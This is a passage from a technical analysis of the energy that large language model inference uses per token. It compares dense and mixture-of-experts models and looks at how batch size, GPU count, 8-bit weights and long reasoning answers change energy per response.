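At a batch size of 1, a single token accounts for the full 38 joules, 18 times the energy per token measured on the leaderboard. At a batch size of 64, each token's share is 0.6 joules. The leaderboard figure is therefore possible only with batching.

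Memory capacity limits how large the batch could have been. Eight H100s, the usual number in one server, have 640 gigabytes of memory, and vLLM uses 90% of it by default. Loading the weights leaves about 170 gigabytes for the KV cache. At 500 kilobytes per token, that is enough for about 340 requests with 1,000 tokens of context each.

### Accounting for the two joules

The table estimates the main components for two batch sizes within that limit. It assumes eight H100s and a context of 1,000 tokens.

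| Component | Batch size 64 (J per token) | Batch size 256 (J per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at 0.52 pJ per FLOP | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Reading weights | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Reading KV cache | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Static power | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Sum | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| Measured | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The arithmetic takes 0.42 joules instead of 0.12 because the measured H100 coefficient is higher than the 300 femtojoules in *Optical Transformers*. The H100 coefficient may be too high here, since 8-bit multiplication should take less energy than 16-bit.

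The static term is the least certain. It uses the 140 watts per GPU that Niu, Sencer and colleagues fitted for much smaller models on a GH200. It also requires a processing speed, which can be estimated from power draw. Oviedo and colleagues cite reports that busy inference servers draw about 70% of their maximum power. If the eight GPUs drew 70% of their combined 5.6 kilowatts, 2.06 joules per token would correspond to about 1,900 tokens per second.

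Prompts probably account for much of the remaining 0.4 to 0.9 joules, because ML.ENERGY's figure includes prefill. The arithmetic for a prompt as long as the answer would add as much as 0.4 joules per output token. Communication between GPUs and wasted arithmetic would add more.

The weights also give a rough split between the two blocks of each layer. In Llama 3.1 405B, the feed-forward matrices hold about 330 billion parameters and the attention matrices 72 billion, so the feed-forward blocks account for about 82% of the layers' weight reading and weight arithmetic. Attention also reads the KV cache, and at a batch size of 64 its total memory traffic equals that of the feed-forward blocks at a context of about 8,000 tokens.

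Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, found a similar shift in the time each block takes. During decoding at contexts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the feed-forward blocks took longer than attention in a 32-billion-parameter model, while attention took longer in an 8-billion-parameter one. Based on earlier studies, they expect attention to dominate in both models beyond about 16,000 tokens. The two blocks together took 94 to 96% of the running time, though these figures are times, not energies.

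### The same model on 16 GPUs

At 16 bits, the weights take up 812 gigabytes and no longer fit on eight H100s. *From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025) ran this version on 16 GPUs in two servers, with 300-token prompts and 300-token answers.

| Load | Time | GPU energy in total | Energy per prompt | Energy per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt | 15.4 s | 21.7 Wh | 21.7 Wh | 260 J |
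| 100 prompts together | 29.4 s | 60.4 Wh | 0.60 Wh | 7.2 J |
| Best result with batching | not given | not given | 0.35 Wh | 4.3 J |

A hundred prompts took less than twice as long as one, and the energy per prompt fell 36-fold.

The paper's text lists the GPUs as A100s, but its summary table lists H100s for the same model. The energy and time for 100 prompts imply an average of 462 watts per GPU, which is above the A100's rated maximum but well within the H100's, so the table is probably right.

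For the single prompt, the energy equation gives 76 joules per token for reading the weights. The GPUs took 51 milliseconds per token, although they could have read the weights in 15 at full speed. At 140 watts per GPU, static power adds roughly 115 joules over those 51 milliseconds. Together, the two terms account for about three quarters of the measured 260 joules. With 100 prompts, the same method accounts for only about half of the 7.2 joules, even with prefill included. A GPU waiting for data from another server can draw much more than its static power, which may explain part of the difference.

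Oviedo and colleagues divide the best result, 0.35 watt-hours, by 1.7 to estimate its 8-bit equivalent. This gives 0.21 watt-hours, the same as the ML.ENERGY figure. The estimate is rough because 1.7 is an average gain in speed, and the answers were shorter than ML.ENERGY's. Per output token, the adjusted result is 2.5 joules, about 20% above ML.ENERGY's, which is still good agreement for two groups with different hardware set-ups.

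### When most of the hardware is waiting

*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a third, much higher measurement, also for the 16-bit model on 16 H100s. The model used roughly 40 joules per token under a standard load and more than 60 under the heaviest. These readings can include CPUs, memory and other server parts, but GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy, so including the other parts cannot explain a tenfold gap.

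Most of the difference comes from speed. In the largest batch setting, the system generated about 48 tokens per second, compared with about 1,000 in Caravaca and colleagues' 100-prompt test. At 48 tokens per second, static power for 16 GPUs would account for about 47 joules per token. The same model on the same number of GPUs can therefore use over ten times as much energy per token, mostly because the GPUs are idle much of the time.

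Communication between GPUs causes some of this waiting. With tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix, and the GPUs exchange partial results in every layer. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU. Wang and colleagues tested both with Qwen2.5-32B on A100s. With tensor parallelism across four GPUs, communication took more than 60% of the processing time during decode. The four GPUs generated 18.6 tokens per second, compared with 22.2 for a single GPU, so the static energy per token would have risen almost fivefold.

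The two studies differ on which arrangement is better for decoding. *TokenPowerBench* found that pure tensor parallelism used the least energy for 405B under every load, because long pipelines left some GPUs idle. Wang and colleagues found that pipelines required less communication, and recommend them for decoding when one GPU isn't enough. But the A100s in their server had fast links only within pairs, which put tensor parallelism at a disadvantage. The best choice probably depends on how the GPUs are connected.

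*Where Do the Joules Go?* also shows that, at a fixed batch size, adding H100s raised the energy per token in 93% of cases, and adding B200s always raised it. Adding GPUs saved energy only when the extra memory allowed larger batches. In one case, a model limited to batches of 64 requests on one H100 could handle batches of 2,048 on two, which lowered its minimum energy per token by 68%.

### Batch size and 8-bit weights

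Across the language models in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, larger batches could reduce energy per token by a factor of three to five. The savings levelled off as the GPUs approached full use. Total power and the delay between tokens increased with batch size.

A factor of three to five is far below the 36-fold drop for Llama 3.1 405B, but much of that drop comes from the first few requests. With 8-bit weights, the energy equation gives 38 joules per token for weights and arithmetic at a batch size of 1, about 5 at 8 and 0.6 at 256. A comparison that starts with several requests misses the steepest part of this drop. Static power, prefill and cache reading also limit the gain at large batch sizes.

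When the ML.ENERGY researchers compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models, 8-bit weights helped least in small batches. By the reasoning above, they should help most there, because they halve the memory traffic that dominates in small batches.

| Batch size | Cases where 8-bit used less energy | Range of change in energy | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +13% to +56% | +30% |
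| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | −12% to +32% | +1% |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −29% to 0% | −11% |

They give two reasons. The 8-bit format requires extra operations to convert and rescale numbers, and these use the GPU inefficiently. The faster 8-bit arithmetic units also help little until a batch contains enough work to fill them, while static power draw continues throughout.

The result may not apply fully to a dense model. Llama 3.1 405B was the only dense language model the study tested in both formats. The others were sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For 405B, *TokenPowerBench* reports that the 8-bit version used about 30% less energy under all three loads. Under the heaviest load, the energy per batch fell from about 45 to 32 kilojoules and the speed rose from 48 to 63 tokens per second. The 8-bit version also fits into a single eight-GPU H100 server, which avoids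 communication between servers. For this model, 8-bit weights therefore look more efficient in normal use, though the evidence for very small batches is limited.

Serving software also affects energy use. For models that fit on four H100s, *TokenPowerBench* found that vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM used 25 to 40% less energy per token than the general-purpose Transformers library, although they used three times as much during prefill. Running without batching increases energy use far more. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, which handles one request at a time, gives 1.72 watt-hours per query for the 16-bit Llama 3.1 70B, while Caravaca and colleagues measured 0.08 watt-hours for the similar Llama 3 70B with batching. The prompts and answers differ, but the 20-fold gap is consistent with the effect of batching on 405B.

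### From the GPUs to the data centre

All the ML.ENERGY figures cover only GPUs, and estimates of what the rest of the server uses vary. Caravaca and colleagues cite a study in which the CPU, memory and disk used about 12% of the total. *TokenPowerBench* puts the GPU share at just over 60%, which leaves just under 40% for everything else. With these shares, 0.21 watt-hours for the GPUs becomes 0.24 to 0.35 watt-hours for the server. Applying the PUE range of 1.05 to 1.40 that Oviedo and colleagues assume for large operators raises the total to 0.25 to 0.49 watt-hours.

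Their own estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is a median of 0.39 watt-hours per query, with half of the simulated queries between 0.19 and 0.68. They combined published processing speeds for eight H100s with assumed ranges for server power, PUE and answer length. They treat the leaderboard's 0.21 as support because it falls within this range. But the range is wide, and the two figures don't count the same energy uses. The adjusted figure of 0.25 to 0.49 is a fairer comparison and also supports their estimate.

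In 2025, MIT Technology Review published a better-known estimate of 3,353 joules per response for a large Llama model, or 6,706 with cooling and other needs, as Futurism reported. The programmer Simon Willison identifies the model as Llama 3.1 405B. The lower figure equals 0.93 watt-hours, more than four times the leaderboard's median. Differences in answer length, precision or batch size could account for the gap.

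### Energy and model size

Wang and colleagues offer the cleanest test of how energy grows with the size of a dense model. They ran models from the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one A100 with 64 input and 256 output tokens. After subtracting the power of the idle GPU, they fitted a straight line to the results:

E = 28.2 J + (57.7 J per billion parameters)

In this fit, size explains 99.8% of the variation in energy (R² = 0.998). The slope is 0.225 joules per output token for each billion parameters, close to the 0.21 joules that reading a billion 16-bit weights on an A100 should take. The two values should be close if the server handled one request at a time, which the overall energy level also suggests.

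Extending the line to 405 billion parameters, 29 times the size of the largest model tested, is unreliable. It gives 92 joules per token for a single user, about a third of what Caravaca and colleagues measured. Subtracting idle power explains part of this difference, and using 16 GPUs in two servers probably explains much of the rest.

With batching, energy use stays nearly proportional to model size, even at 405 billion parameters. The table converts results from Caravaca and colleagues for four dense Llama models on H100s, with 300 input tokens and 300 output tokens.

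| Model | GPUs | One prompt (J per output token) | Best result with batching (J per output token) | Batched result per billion parameters (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | not given | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 260 | 4.3 | 0.010 |

Llama 3.1 405B has 51 times as many parameters as the 8B model. It uses 47 times as much energy with batching but 78 times as much for a single prompt, when the additional GPUs are mostly idle.

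Parameter count is a much weaker guide to energy use across different model families and hardware. In Caravaca and colleagues' full data on 155 original and modified models, it explains only 49% of the variation. For example, OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, used more than twice as much energy as the 18-layer Gemma 2B on the same GPU, although both have about 2.6 billion parameters. A statistical model that also used the hardware, the batch size and the language model's dimensions predicted the energy use of Qwen2.5-14B, which was not in the data used to fit it, with an average error of about 10%.

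Caravaca and colleagues also changed one dimension of a model at a time. Energy rose in proportion to the number of layers, as expected. Narrowing Gemma 7B below a certain width saved little energy: a version with 1.1 billion parameters used almost as much as one with 2.8 billion. They conclude that energy grows with the square of the width. Their experiment is a poor test of this because they kept the inner size of the feed-forward blocks fixed, so the parameter count grew only in proportion to width.

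*TokenPowerBench* measured a 7.3-fold rise in energy per token between the Llama 3 models with 1 and 70 billion parameters, a 70-fold increase in size. This growth is slower than linear, although the paper describes it as faster than linear. All these tests used a server with four H100s, far more than a 1-billion-parameter model needs, so unused capacity probably inflated the smallest model's energy per token.

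A model that barely fits its hardware can use disproportionately more energy. When Caravaca and colleagues varied the depth of Llama 3 70B on two A100s, energy rose linearly with the number of layers until they reached the original 80, where it rose more steeply. At that size, the weights left room for only about 18,000 tokens of KV cache, too few to process all the requests together.

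## Trillion-parameter models that use part of their weights per token

In the batched measurements of dense models, energy per token grew almost in proportion to size, so a dense model with a trillion parameters would probably need about five joules per token on the hardware that ran Llama 3.1 405B. The open models that have reached this size have a mixture-of-experts design and use only 3 to 5% of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic by the same factor. But servers still have to store all the weights, and they have to read nearly all of them when they handle many requests together, so the total energy usually falls by much less than the arithmetic.

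### How a token reaches its experts

Mixture-of-experts models keep the attention block and replace the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a typical example, with dimensions listed in ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*. All but the first of its 61 layers have 384 experts each. A token passes through such a layer in four steps:

1. A small matrix, the router, multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers and produces 384 scores, one for each expert.
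2. The software selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Each selected expert converts the 7,168 numbers to 2,048 and back to 7,168.
4. The layer adds up the eight results, weighted by their scores, together with the result of a shared expert that processes every token.

The router selects experts separately in every layer for every token. An expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million weights, so the 384 experts in each of the 60 layers hold 1.01 trillion weights in total, almost the whole model. A token uses nine experts per layer, or 24 billion weights across all layers, and attention and the remaining parts bring the active total to 32 billion. The router adds little computation, since its 2.8 million weights per layer are less than 1% of those in the nine experts.

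The 12Ld² rule would give this model 38 billion parameters, so it is no longer a guide to a model's size.

The energy argument for sparse models of this size goes back to *GLaM* (2021), in which Du, Huang and colleagues at Google described a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Half of its layers have 64 experts each, and each token uses two of the experts in each of those layers, so about 97 billion parameters are active per token. Training took 456 megawatt-hours, roughly a third of the paper's figure for GPT-3, and a forward pass needs about half of GPT-3's FLOPs per token. The inference comparison counts only arithmetic, but a server also has to keep all of GLaM's weights in memory, and it has seven times as many as GPT-3.

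### The size of current models

The table lists GLaM, five newer models with downloadable weights, and Llama 3.1 405B for comparison. The last column gives the energy for arithmetic with the weights, calculated at the H100's 0.52 picojoules per FLOP.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers (L) | Width (d) | Experts per token | Arithmetic (J per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
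| GLaM (2021) | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion | 64 | 8,192 | 2 of 64 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 8 of 256, 1 shared | 0.04 |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 7,168 | 8 of 384, 1 shared | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | – | 7,168 | – | 0.05 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 7,168 | 16 of 896, 2 shared | 0.11 |
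| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | – | – | 4 of 128, 1 shared | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 406 billion | 406 billion | 126 | 16,384 | dense | 0.42 |

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives total and active parameter counts for the first version of K2 that match those of K2.6. Its successor, K3, was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026). K3's dimensions come from Kimi's model card. The counts for V4-Pro come from DeepSeek, while NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives 1.65 trillion parameters for the August release. That release includes an extra module for speculative decoding, in which a small helper predicts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The module may account for some of the difference.

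Counts of active parameters also vary slightly by convention. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives 49 billion, but Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, counts 52 billion, including the embedding and output layers. The larger count would raise the arithmetic energy estimate by 6%.

Real trillion-parameter models have grown by adding experts, and the four newer ones with a listed width are narrower than GPT-3. The smallest hypothetical dense model in *Optical Transformers* has 2.4 trillion parameters and a width of 40,960. K3 has more parameters than that but needs only a twenty-third of the arithmetic per token.

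K3's experts appear to be narrower still. The model card lists a "latent" dimension of 3,584 for them, half the model's width, which suggests that each layer compresses a token before its experts process it. The parameter count supports this reading, because experts with three 3,584 × 3,072 matrices each would hold 2.7 trillion weights in total, while full-width experts would hold 5.4 trillion.

Lockwood explains in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* that V4-Pro's first three mixture-of-experts layers use a fixed rule, not a learned router, to assign tokens to experts. This let DeepSeek drop the dense feed-forward blocks that its earlier V3 model had.

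### A sparse trillion against a dense trillion

For Mistral Large 4, the arithmetic with the weights takes

2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 0.52 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 0.051 J per token

A dense model with the same 1.05 trillion parameters would take

2 × 1.05 × 10¹² × 0.52 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 1.09 J per token

The dense model needs 21 times as much. This factor is the ratio of total to active parameters, so it holds on any chip. At the 300 femtojoules per MAC used in *Optical Transformers*, the sparse model would need 0.015 joules and the dense model 0.32 joules.

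With a single user, memory traffic falls by the same factor, because the server fetches only the experts used for each token. With 8-bit weights, Large 4 reads 49 gigabytes per token and the dense model reads 1,050 gigabytes. At the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit, these reads use 4.6 joules for Large 4 and 98 joules for the dense model.

This saving shrinks once the server batches requests, because different tokens select different experts. Suppose that each token picks k of a layer's E experts at random. A batch of B tokens then uses, on average, the share

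1 − (1 − k/E)^B

of the experts. For Large 4, which uses 4 of 128, a batch of 64 already needs 87% of them. The next table applies the energy equation to Large 4 and to its dense counterpart. These are estimates for arithmetic and weight reading only, with 8-bit weights, and they leave out the KV cache, static power and communication between GPUs.

| Batch size | Share of experts read | Mistral Large 4 (J per token) | Dense, same size (J per token) | Ratio |
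|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4.6 | 99 | 21 |
| 16 | 40% | 2.6 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 87% | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 0.43 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 0.15 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 0.07 | 1.1 | 15 |

The sparse model's advantage is smallest at a batch size of around 64. At that size, it reads almost as many weights as the dense model, and reading them takes more energy than the arithmetic in both. In much larger batches, each token's share of the reading becomes small, so arithmetic dominates the dense model's energy use and the ratio rises back towards 21.

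If K3 routed each token to 16 of its 896 experts at random, it would use 68% of its experts in a batch of 64 and 99% in a batch of 256. Requests on similar subjects may favour the same experts, which would lower these shares somewhat, although developers usually train their models to spread tokens evenly.

Batches also have to be much larger to keep the processor busy. For a dense model with 16-bit weights on an H100, about 300 requests are enough. In Large 4, each expert receives on average one token in 32, so the batch must contain about 9,600 requests. For K3, it must contain about 16,800. Prefill needs far fewer requests, since a single 10,000-token prompt gives each of K3's experts about 180 tokens.

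Designers have also reduced memory traffic in other ways. DeepSeek stores V4-Pro's experts at 4 bits per weight and most of its other parameters at 8, and K3 also has 4-bit weights, according to SemiAnalysis. Reading a 4-bit weight takes half as much energy as reading an 8-bit one. These models also compress the KV cache. One of V4-Pro's two kinds of attention shrinks it 128-fold, according to Lockwood. Smaller caches leave room for more requests at once, which sparse models need more than dense ones do.

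### The Qwen 3 comparison

Alibaba's Qwen 3 family includes both dense and sparse models, which allows a fairly direct comparison on real hardware. *Where Do the Joules Go?* tested five of them on graduate-level science questions and took each model's most efficient configuration on B200 GPUs. The dense 32B model used 0.31 joules per token. The sparse 30B model, which activates 3 billion parameters, used 3.56 times less, or about 0.09 joules.

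The sparse model does about a tenth of the dense model's arithmetic, so it achieved most of the theoretical saving in this test but lost a substantial part. Both models store nearly the same amount of weights, and a large batch reads almost all of them in either model. The sparse model's KV cache is only 2.7 times smaller (98 kilobytes per token compared with 262, at 16 bits). The dense model's answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, so the cache made up a large part of the memory traffic.

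The 235B model activates 22 billion parameters per token, about a third fewer than the dense 32B model, but it needed more energy per token. *Where Do the Joules Go?* attributes this to the extra GPUs needed to hold all its weights. Even at 8 bits per weight, they take up 235 gigabytes, more than the 180 gigabytes of memory on one B200. The dense model fits on one B200 at 16 bits.

The GPU count is probably only part of the reason. At equal batch size, an 8-bit version of the 235B model reads 3.6 times as many bytes of weights per token as the 16-bit dense model, even before any communication between GPUs.

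The lowest result for the 8-bit 235B model was about 0.4 joules per token, on four B200s. If energy grew in proportion to size from the 32B model, a dense 235B model would need about 2.3 joules per token, nearly six times as much. This is an extrapolation because the study did not include a dense model of this size from the same family.

Energy per token depends heavily on how much memory is left for requests. Two B200s ran out of memory earlier than four, so they could not match the four's lowest energy per token. With a limit of 100 milliseconds between tokens, moving the 235B model from H100s to B200s reduced its energy per token by 82% on the science questions, while the median saving across all language-model comparisons was 35%. The H100's smaller memory probably explains much of the difference. But with a 50-millisecond limit, eight H100s running a non-reasoning version of the model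 at 8 bits used 33% less energy than two B200s. The H100s could handle 192 requests within that limit, and the B200s only 64.

*Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) compared OLMoE, a much smaller model that activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, with dense models from the same developers. OLMoE used much less energy than the dense 7B model, but up to 54% more than the dense 1B model, which does a similar amount of arithmetic.

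Fernandez and colleagues attribute the gap to the software routine that runs the experts. It was 20% slower than ordinary matrix multiplication at a batch size of 1 and 63% slower at 8, while the routing step added very little delay. Inefficient code can explain the gap at a batch size of 1. At 8, memory traffic probably also contributes, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts per token, and eight tokens would together use about two thirds of them. Better software would remove only part of the gap.

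### DeepSeek-R1 on eight B200s

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, is the largest model for which *Where Do the Joules Go?* shows a full batch-size curve. The researchers ran it on eight B200s with the science questions. As the batch grew, energy per token fell and tokens per second rose linearly until the GPUs ran out of memory for more requests. By contrast, Qwen 3 Coder 30B, a sparse model small enough for one B200, levelled off at a batch size of about 512 on a code-completion task.

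The energy equation suggests why R1's curve had not flattened. Reading its 671 gigabytes of 8-bit weights takes about 63 joules at the H100's rate, shared across the batch, while arithmetic takes 0.04 joules for each token. Doubling the batch from 256 to 512 would therefore cut the total from 0.28 to 0.16 joules per token, or 43%. The same step would save only 13% for Llama 3.1 405B, because arithmetic already takes most of its energy at a batch of 256. These values are only rough because the B200 needs less energy per operation than the H100, but the contrast comes from each model's ratio of weights to arithmetic per token and should hold on either chip.

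R1's energy per token on eight GPUs is therefore higher than the design requires. A larger group of GPUs could hold more requests at once, and each GPU would store fewer experts. This would save energy only if enough users were waiting to fill the larger batches.

### What communication between GPUs adds

Operators usually spread the experts over several GPUs, an arrangement called expert parallelism. In each layer, the server has to send a token's list of numbers to the GPUs that hold its selected experts and then collect the results. In Kimi K2.6, with 16-bit numbers and every selected expert on another GPU, this comes to 14 megabytes per token:

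60 layers × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 2 directions × 2 bytes ≈ 14 MB

At a batch size of 256 and 8 bits per weight, the same token's share of the weight reading is almost 4 gigabytes. Even if sending a bit between GPUs took ten times as much energy as reading one from memory, the transfers would add less than 4% to the energy for reading weights.

Waiting uses more energy, because the 60 layers require 120 exchanges at every decode step and GPUs draw static power while they wait for data. Fernandez and colleagues measured how splitting a model this way affects energy use in a dense model, Llama 3.1 8B, handling one request at a time. Compared with one GPU, two GPUs shortened the run by 40% and used 29% more energy, while four shortened it by 61% and used 55% more. Running four GPUs for 39% of the original time takes about 1.55 times as much GPU time, so almost all the extra energy in this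 case corresponds to the extra GPU time.

GPUs wait longer when work is divided unevenly among them. Because of a software limitation, *Joules* had to run the 8-bit version of Qwen 3 Coder 480B with separate requests on each GPU during attention. GPUs with short requests stood idle until the GPU with the longest ones had finished, and the 8-bit version used more energy than the 16-bit one at every batch size. With expert parallelism, a GPU that holds several popular experts can similarly delay all the others.

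### Measurements above a trillion parameters

Published measurements in joules per token are still hard to find for models with more than a trillion parameters. The closest is *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact*, a 2026 comparison by the cloud provider Neuralwatt. It uses 24 hours of energy data from customers' requests to Kimi K3 and two smaller sparse models, GLM 5.2 (753 billion parameters, 40 billion active) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (304 billion, 13 billion active). Its text reports relative energy per output token, shown here next to the models' relative sizes.

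| Model | Total parameters (GLM 5.2 = 1) | Active parameters (GLM 5.2 = 1) | Energy per output token (GLM 5.2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

K3 used about as much energy as expected from its total parameter count, but V4-Flash used about half as much as expected from either its total or its active count. Neuralwatt runs the models on different hardware (H200, B200 and B300 GPUs) and in different configurations, and doesn't present the data as a controlled comparison. Most of its traffic comes from AI agents, whose prompts are much longer than their answers, so differences in prompt processing may also affect the results. The data are a rough check that a 2.8-trillion-parameter model uses a few times as much energy per token as one with 753 billion, but they can't separate the effect of active parameters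 from that of total parameters.

K3 also had an unusually large gap between the energy used to generate a token and the energy used to read one, which fits its design. During decode with a batch of 256, each of K3's 896 experts processes fewer than five tokens on average, while each processes many more when the model reads a long prompt.

Neuralwatt does give absolute figures for one task, the analysis for the article. K3 used 0.32 kilowatt-hours, GLM 5.2 used 0.17 and V4-Flash used 0.007. K3's total is about 1,500 times the GPU energy of a median chat query to Llama 3.1 405B, because an agent makes many requests with long prompts. Each model did the task only once, and V4-Flash left parts unfinished.

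Some other published numbers are for power capacity rather than consumption. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token*, a guide to the InferenceX benchmark, distinguishes measured energy from "provisioned" energy, which also includes the facility's overhead. The benchmark omits measured values when the sensor data are invalid or it is unclear which equipment they cover.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the parameter counts of their leading models, so any energy figure derived from a supposed size is an estimate. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* matches each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, rather than guessing its size directly. The group measured the open models in more than 2,400 test runs covering over 425 million tokens. The dashboard estimates the closed model's energy per token from the measured power curves and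 adds the energy used by the host server, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution.

These results are also estimates, and they depend on how well the matched models resemble the closed one. Two models with similar performance can have different numbers of active and total parameters, and their operators can run them at different batch sizes. For a model of Mistral Large 4's shape, the energy equation gives 1.4 joules per token at a batch size of 64 and 0.15 at 1,024, so batch size alone can change the result about ninefold.

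## Long contexts and long answers: the case of Qwen 3 32B

A longer answer uses more energy because it needs more forward passes, each new token requires reading more cache, and the larger cache per request forces the server to use smaller batches.

Qwen 3 32B shows all three effects because users can switch its reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before answering. *Where Do the Joules Go?* ran it on one B200 GPU, with reasoning off for conversation and on for graduate-level science questions.

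| GPU measurements | Conversation | Science questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest batch size | 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Mean output tokens | 627 | 7,035 | 11.2 |
| Energy per token at batch size 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J | 1.5 |
| Energy per token at the largest batch size | 0.151 J | 0.312 J | 2.1 |
| Energy per response | 95 J | 2,192 J | 23 |

The 23-fold rise is the product of three factors. The science answers had 11.2 times as many tokens, and each token took 1.5 times as much energy at the same batch size. Conversation could also run at a batch size of 512, which lowered its energy per token by a factor of 1.4. The extra tokens have the largest effect, but the other two factors together double the result. The task changed along with the reasoning setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much energy reasoning would add for the same question.

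The factor of 1.5 is about what the cache should cause. Qwen 3 32B stores 262 kilobytes per token in the cache. In a 7,035-token answer, each new token follows an average of about 3,500 earlier answer tokens, compared with about 310 in a conversation, so the GPU reads an extra 0.84 gigabytes per token. Reading this would use 0.08 joules at the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit, or 0.16 joules at the 0.19 joules per gigabyte that Niu and colleagues fitted on the GB300, a close relative of the B200. The measured increase was 0.10 joules, which is between the two estimates.

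The batch is smaller because memory is limited. The 16-bit weights fill about 66 of the B200's 180 gigabytes, and at vLLM's default settings the rest holds about 370,000 tokens of cache. That is 720 tokens per request at a batch size of 512 and 2,900 at 128. The science answers need more than 2,900 tokens on average, so the server probably ran closer to 100 requests at a time than its configured limit of 128.

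Other models behaved similarly. Averaged over all the models tested on B200s, the science questions produced 10 times as many tokens as conversation and used 25 times as much energy per response (4,625 joules compared with 184). Researchers at Microsoft model a similar increase in answer length for deployed services.

### How large the cache gets

Each key-value head in a layer has its own keys and values, so the size of the cache per token is

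2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 16 bits, this gives

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 MB per token

At the model's context limit of 131,072 tokens, a single request fills 68 gigabytes. The server reads all of it for each generated token:

68 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits × 11.68 × 10⁻¹² J ≈ 6 J

This is three times the total energy per token that ML.ENERGY measured for the same model in ordinary chat. The estimate would be about 12 joules at the 0.18 joules per gigabyte that Niu and colleagues fitted on the GH200.

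The loss of batching adds even more energy. Eight H100s have room for about 170 gigabytes of cache next to the model's 8-bit weights, enough for two requests of this length. Reading the weights takes 38 joules, or 19 joules for each request. At this length, attention requires a third more arithmetic than the weights do (n/6d), which brings the energy for arithmetic to about 1 joule. The total is then 26 joules per token before static power, more than ten times the chat figure, and most of it comes from reading the weights for only two requests.

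GPT-3's cache takes nine times as much memory per token (4.7 megabytes) because, in its older design, all 96 heads in each of the 96 layers keep their own keys and values. At 131,072 tokens, far beyond GPT-3's limit, one user's cache would fill 618 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of eight H100s, and reading it would take 58 joules per token.

### Why a long answer's energy outgrows its length

The first generated token reads only the prompt's cache, while the last one reads the prompt's and that of almost the whole answer. For a prompt of T_in tokens and an answer of T_out tokens, Vartziotis and colleagues give the number of cached tokens read over the whole answer as

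T_in × T_out + T_out(T_out − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the answer's length. For Qwen 3 32B, it is 0.2 million reads for the average conversational answer and 25 million for the average science answer, which is 11 times as long and needs 126 times as many reads. At 11.68 picojoules per bit, these reads use about 5 joules for the conversational answer and 606 joules for the science answer, or 5% and 28% of the measured energy per response. Niu and colleagues fitted a higher energy per bit, which would double both shares.

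Ellis-Mohr, Hartman and Varshney (2026), in *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models*, write the total energy for Ω generated tokens as

E = αΩ + βΩ²

Here α is the energy per token that doesn't depend on context, and β sets how fast the energy used by attention grows with context. Doubling the length of the answer doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The two terms are equal at α/β tokens, which for Qwen 3 32B at a batch size of 128 would be between 8,000 and 16,000. In practice the curve steepens at shorter lengths, because answers that long force the server to use smaller batches, which raises α.

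Their own formula for β includes the energy of attention's arithmetic but not of reading the cache, so it understates the effect. They use it to compare a small and a large model that must reach the same reliability. In their simulation, the small model uses less energy on easy tasks, but on hard ones it has to generate so many tokens that it uses more energy than the large model.

Measurements confirm the shape of the curve. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 GPU with 16 requests at a time and 512-token prompts. The energy per output token was 0.55 joules for answers of 128 tokens and 2.36 joules for answers of 8,192. The trend reversed for the shortest answers tested, of 10 tokens, because the energy used to process the prompt was divided among so few output tokens.

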